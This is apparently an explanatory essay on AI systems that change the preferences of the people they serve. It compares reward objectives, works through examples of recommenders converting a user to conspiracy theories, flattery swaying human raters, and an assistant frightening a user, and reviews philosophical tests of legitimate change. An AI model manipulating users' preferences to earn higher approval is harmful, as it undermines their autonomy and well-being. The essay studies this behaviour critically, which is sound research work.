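| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What happens to Bob | Main problem |
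|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step, as she is then | Converted | The system gains by making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end, judging every step | Converted | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person at the start, judging every step | Left alone | It can entrench her first preferences or push her away from them |
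| Natural-shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the system | Left alone | It ignores any improvement in her preferences that the system could bring about |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system may not influence her | Left alone | It often permits little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, judging only the next step | Left alone | It misses delayed harm and makes the system less capable |
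| Privileged reward | One chosen state of mind, judging every step | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to decide which state of mind is right |
| ParetoUD | Every state of mind she could reach | Left alone | It often permits only inaction |

Final reward creates the strongest incentive to convert Bob. Even with a horizon of one step, converting him earns 100, compared with 10 for doing nothing, because final reward evaluates the conversion step using the preferences he has afterward.

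Existing training methods roughly resemble some of these objectives, though Carroll and colleagues describe the matches as informal. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning on clicks resembles real-time reward, since each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. Training a language model on human feedback resembles final reward, because a rater judges an answer after reading all of it, by which time flattery or a confident tone may have swayed her. If we count a whole answer as one step, the same training resembles myopic reward. In practice, developers pool ratings from many people in many states of mind, so the system learns a mixture that nobody chose.

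### When serving the first preferences backfires

Initial reward can be unsafe even though the system cannot raise its score by changing the person's standards. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when developers collect his ratings. The recommender will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he loses interest, it will convert him back. Collecting new ratings later may not help, because the recommender will have kept him converted and he will ask for more conspiracy theories.

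A second example uses Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook soup together. A human player likes delivering plates and doesn't care about onions, but each onion she delivers moves her halfway towards caring only about onions. An AI partner that serves her initial preferences has a reason to stop her from delivering an onion, even when the delivery would improve their score, because she would then want to spend less time on plates. A partner that maximises real-time reward may instead block the plates until she gives in and delivers onions. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so a player who loves onions has more to enjoy.

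Serving someone's initial preferences can also require changing those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would make him unhappy. Once he becomes one, he hates it. An assistant that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he then scores every step as a poet at −10.

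In a stranger example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An assistant can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three and drinks two. With his original preferences, Charlie scores drinking one unit at −1 and would score drinking two at 0. Once frightened, he scores drinking two at −5, because he worries more and still misses his target.

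### Why changing the horizon does not remove the incentive

Carroll and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a system that maximises real-time reward will always influence people if its horizon is long enough. Their Theorem 1 covers cases with a finite number of situations, two states of mind, no randomness, and an action that changes the first state of mind into the second for good. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average reward per step in the long run when the system follows policy π from situation s and state of mind θ. Suppose that some policy π satisfies

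r̄(π, s′, θ_new) − max r̄(π′, s_0, θ_old) > ε

for a positive number ε. Here s_0 is the starting situation, s′ is the situation just after the influence, and the maximum covers every policy π′ that never influences the person. Then, for any sufficiently long horizon, every optimal policy influences her.

The proof works because bringing about the change loses a fixed number of points, while the gain grows with every step. If influence loses 1,000 points and then earns one extra point per step, it makes up the loss after 1,000 steps. For Bob, the first step scores 110 points less than doing nothing, and each later step scores 90 more. The theorem doesn't strictly cover him, because his conversion is reversible, but the arithmetic is the same. The condition depends only on the scores, so it can hold whether the change is good or bad for the person.

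A short horizon removes the incentive for influence that takes a long time to increase reward, but it can create an incentive for influence that increases reward immediately and does harm later. For example, clickbait gets a click now but makes users trust the recommender less, so a system that optimizes only for the next step chooses it. A longer horizon may prevent this, which is partly why YouTube explored longer horizons. However, it might also let a recommender learn to addict its users, which takes many steps.

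Sometimes the incentive to influence someone exists only at intermediate horizons. In one of the paper's examples, leaving the person alone earns 1 point per step. Influencing her loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, with the reward eventually falling below zero. Influence is the better choice only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so a designer who tested the system at horizons of 5 and 20 would see no problem.

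A system's horizon can also be hard to identify. A recommender might choose one video at a time, picking whichever has the longest predicted viewing time for the whole session. If its developers keep retraining it on the sessions it produces, it learns which videos lead to long sessions given its own later choices. Carroll and colleagues show that with accurate enough predictions, this process ends in the same policy as reinforcement learning over the whole session, even though choosing one video at a time seems short-sighted.

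### Changes that every self would accept

ParetoUD, the last objective in the table, allows influence only if no version of the person would object. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(do nothing) for every θ in Θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total reward when state of mind θ scores every step. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one state of mind and at least as good for all the rest. The test never compares one state of mind's scores with another's, so it avoids the difficulty with adding up Bob's.

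The test works well for Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. An assistant can encourage either career. Taylor the cook would prefer cooking and Taylor the teacher would prefer teaching, but both of them and the undecided Taylor prefer either career to staying stuck. Encouraging either one is therefore unambiguously desirable, though the test doesn't determine which to choose.

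For Bob, only doing nothing passes the test. Original Bob scores three steps of doing nothing at 30, and replacing any of them with conspiracy theories lowers his total by 110. The same happens whenever doing nothing is the single best policy for even one state of mind the person could reach. The test thus gives a veto to people who don't exist yet and whom only the system could create, so a system with more ways of changing people faces more vetoes. For example, if an AI tutor could teach so badly that a pupil came to hate all lessons, that possible pupil would veto good lessons too.

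The test can also be too permissive. Frightening Charlie passes it, because every version of Charlie would rather he drank two units than one. Yet he would then score his days at −5 instead of −1. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess. Their reward functions score situations and actions but cannot directly score a change from one state of mind to another, so Charlie cannot directly object to being frightened.

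### The same numbers with a different story

Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can leave her alone or nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates being left alone 10 and being nudged −100. Once she is energised, she rates being left alone −100 and being nudged 100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired.

These numbers are identical to Bob's. Many people would still want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone. No rule based only on the scores and how states of mind change can give both results. With the mice, the difficulty was that behaviour did not reveal the reward function. Here the system knows every reward function, but that isn't enough to determine what it should do.

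Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the two cases look identical partly because the numbers leave out relevant facts. The theories shown to Bob may be false, for instance, and Diana may have hired the trainer to push her. A fuller description would distinguish the cases, but someone would have to decide which facts matter and how much.

Treating the person's state of mind as part of the situation allows a single fixed reward function, but the designer must still choose which preferences to serve, as in Armstrong's heroin example. Carroll and colleagues prove that any of the objectives can be rewritten as an ordinary task with fixed rewards if the description of the situation includes everything that has happened. The rewritten task still depends on which objective the designer chose.

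### How far the argument reaches

These small examples, with scores the researchers invented, show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. If original Bob gave conspiracy theories −5 instead of −100, his conversion would seem much less troubling. The researchers also used their own judgement about which outcomes are acceptable, and they say that readers may disagree.

Bob's example also mixes values with beliefs. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available method would infer from her at the time, so it can reflect mistakes, moods and hunger. They would prefer not to count a change of belief as a change of reward, but doubt that anyone can fully separate the two. If Bob's conversion consists mostly of new false beliefs, a system could estimate what he would want if he were better informed, and give much less weight to his approval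 after the conversion. This approach wouldn't resolve the case of the unhappy poet, who need not be mistaken about anything.

The researchers argue that assuming full knowledge strengthens their conclusion, because the question of whom to serve remains even then. This is right, but a real system would not have full knowledge, and it would need to find out how a converted Bob would score things without converting him. The researchers suggest learning this from people who are already in that state, which assumes that people in the same state have the same reward function and change in the same way. Answers in the kidney study varied so much within a few days that it would be hard to establish that two people were in the same state.

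Asking people about their preferences may also change those preferences. *Constructive Alignment* draws on experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they heard its survival rate than when they heard its death rate, although the two figures were equivalent. If people partly form their preferences while answering, there may be no complete set of scores for the system to discover beforehand.

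The definition of influence compares a system with an inactive one, but it is often unclear what an inactive system would do. A recommender that does nothing might show the newest posts, the most popular ones or an empty page. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing news as the default because they expect that a site ranking posts by users' votes would show it. They call this choice somewhat arbitrary. A different default could change whether the same feed counts as influence.

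Experiments can sometimes provide a baseline. *Constructive Alignment* cites a randomised study before the 2018 US election in which some people lost access to Facebook. They followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. But spending a few weeks without Facebook while friends still use it differs from living in a world where it never existed.

The baseline also isn't always worth protecting. If someone is becoming addicted, a system that lets her preferences develop naturally will not prevent it.

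### Weighing past, present and future selves

Philosophers considered this question before AI researchers did. Parfit discussed a theory on which it is rational to act on one's present aims, without giving special weight to later ones. Carroll and colleagues consider this broadly equivalent to initial reward. Parfit also doubted that anyone can evaluate a life from outside time, since every evaluation is made at a particular moment in that life. L. A. Paul argues that we have no rational basis for choosing an experience that will change who we are.

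Richard Pettigrew disagrees with Paul and proposes that a person should choose by a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and future selves. For Bob, let w be the weight on his original self and 1 − w the weight on his converted self. Each step then scores

- 10w − 100(1 − w) for doing nothing, and
- −100w + 100(1 − w) for showing conspiracy theories.

If Bob's original and converted selves get equal weight, doing nothing scores −45 and showing him conspiracy theories scores 0, so under the proposal Bob should become a conspiracy theorist. Leaving him alone scores higher only if his original self gets more than about 65 per cent of the weight. If converted Bob held the same views but expressed them in numbers ten times as large, that threshold would rise to about 95 per cent. The proposal therefore needs a reason for the weights and a common scale for the two selves' preferences.

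The weights may also change when the person does. Suppose Bob would give his original self 80 per cent of the weight before converting and 20 per cent afterwards. A recommender that asked him for his weights before each step would leave him alone at first, but if he came across conspiracy theories elsewhere and converted, it would keep him converted. Carroll and colleagues worry that this would make the recommender's plans inconsistent. They also point out that Pettigrew's theory is about people making their own decisions, whereas they are asking about a system that can influence the selves whose preferences it weighs.

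A related debate concerns nudges, which institutions use to steer people's choices. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges afterwards that it made her better off. Pettigrew replies that a manipulative nudge can produce this approval, and suggests requiring her approval both before and after. Converting Bob passes Paul and Sunstein's test but fails Pettigrew's. Unambiguous desirability extends Pettigrew's test to long sequences of actions and to every state of mind the person could reach, including those she never enters.

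### Which changes are legitimate?

All of these proposals evaluate a change by what the person thinks of its results. A change can also be evaluated by how it came about. Nora Ammann argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that human values are malleable, that some changes are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to influence these changes. She concludes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* develops the same argument over several essays.

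The second half of that requirement rules out some cautious designs, such as the AI partner that keeps the Overcooked player away from onions. A system that never influenced anyone in the sense defined above would not do this, but it also couldn't help people who want to change.

One plausible test of whether a preference change is legitimate is how far the person directed it herself. If Diana hired the trainer because she wants to become someone who exercises, she is directing the change even when she is too tired to welcome it. Bob never asked for conspiracy theories, and his recommender selected them because users who come to believe them give higher scores.

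This test works poorly for people who bind their later selves. Alice freely told her assistant to refuse her requests for unhealthy food, and later she just as freely told it to stop refusing. Both decisions look self-directed, so we still need to know whether the earlier or the later one has authority.

*Constructive Alignment* argues that a system cannot avoid influencing people's preferences. It divides preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and a sense of identity to abstract values, and says that people form all of them partly through interaction with other people, tools and media. To limit the system's influence, the paper proposes that it should improve people's well-being only within five constraints.

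| Constraint | What it requires | Would converting Bob satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The person's wants, goals and values should not conflict too much | Unclear |
| Reflective endorsement | At the end, she should not strongly regret what happened | Yes, because converted Bob approves |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences should not move too far or too fast from a baseline | Depends on the limits |
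| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that shape her preferences should not increase | No, if the theories are false |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | When it is unclear what she wants, she should keep her options open | Probably not, if conversion narrows what he is willing to consider |

Epistemic integrity distinguishes Bob's case from Diana's, since a nudge to exercise need not mislead anyone. But it would not protect someone if a system turned him into a keen gambler while giving him accurate odds. The proposal relies on its other constraints for that case. One of these, reflective endorsement, is weak protection because the system has already changed the person whose endorsement counts.

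Bounded influence is the most direct limit. It compares the person's expected preferences under the system's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀, and requires

Σ d(E[θ_t | π], E[θ_t | π₀]) ≤ B,

where d is a measure of distance, the sum runs over all time steps, and B is the total amount of influence allowed. A second limit applies to each single step. The baseline need not be inaction. For an educational system, it could be the effect of a human tutor.

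As written, the formula compares averages, so it can miss large changes. Suppose someone would stay in the political middle without a feed, but the feed is equally likely to push her strongly towards either of two opposing views. Her expected position is the same with and without the feed, so the distance is zero, even though the feed is certain to make her more extreme. Carroll and colleagues' definition would count this as influence, because it compares the probabilities of all possible states of mind.

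*Constructive Alignment* is a sketch that nobody has yet tested on a working system. It leaves open how to measure the distance between two sets of preferences, which baseline to use and how large B should be. It also doesn't claim that its five constraints are the only reasonable ones. Setting B would be especially hard because a good teacher may change a pupil's preferences more than a conspiracy video changes Bob's, so a limit strict enough to stop the video could also stop the teacher.
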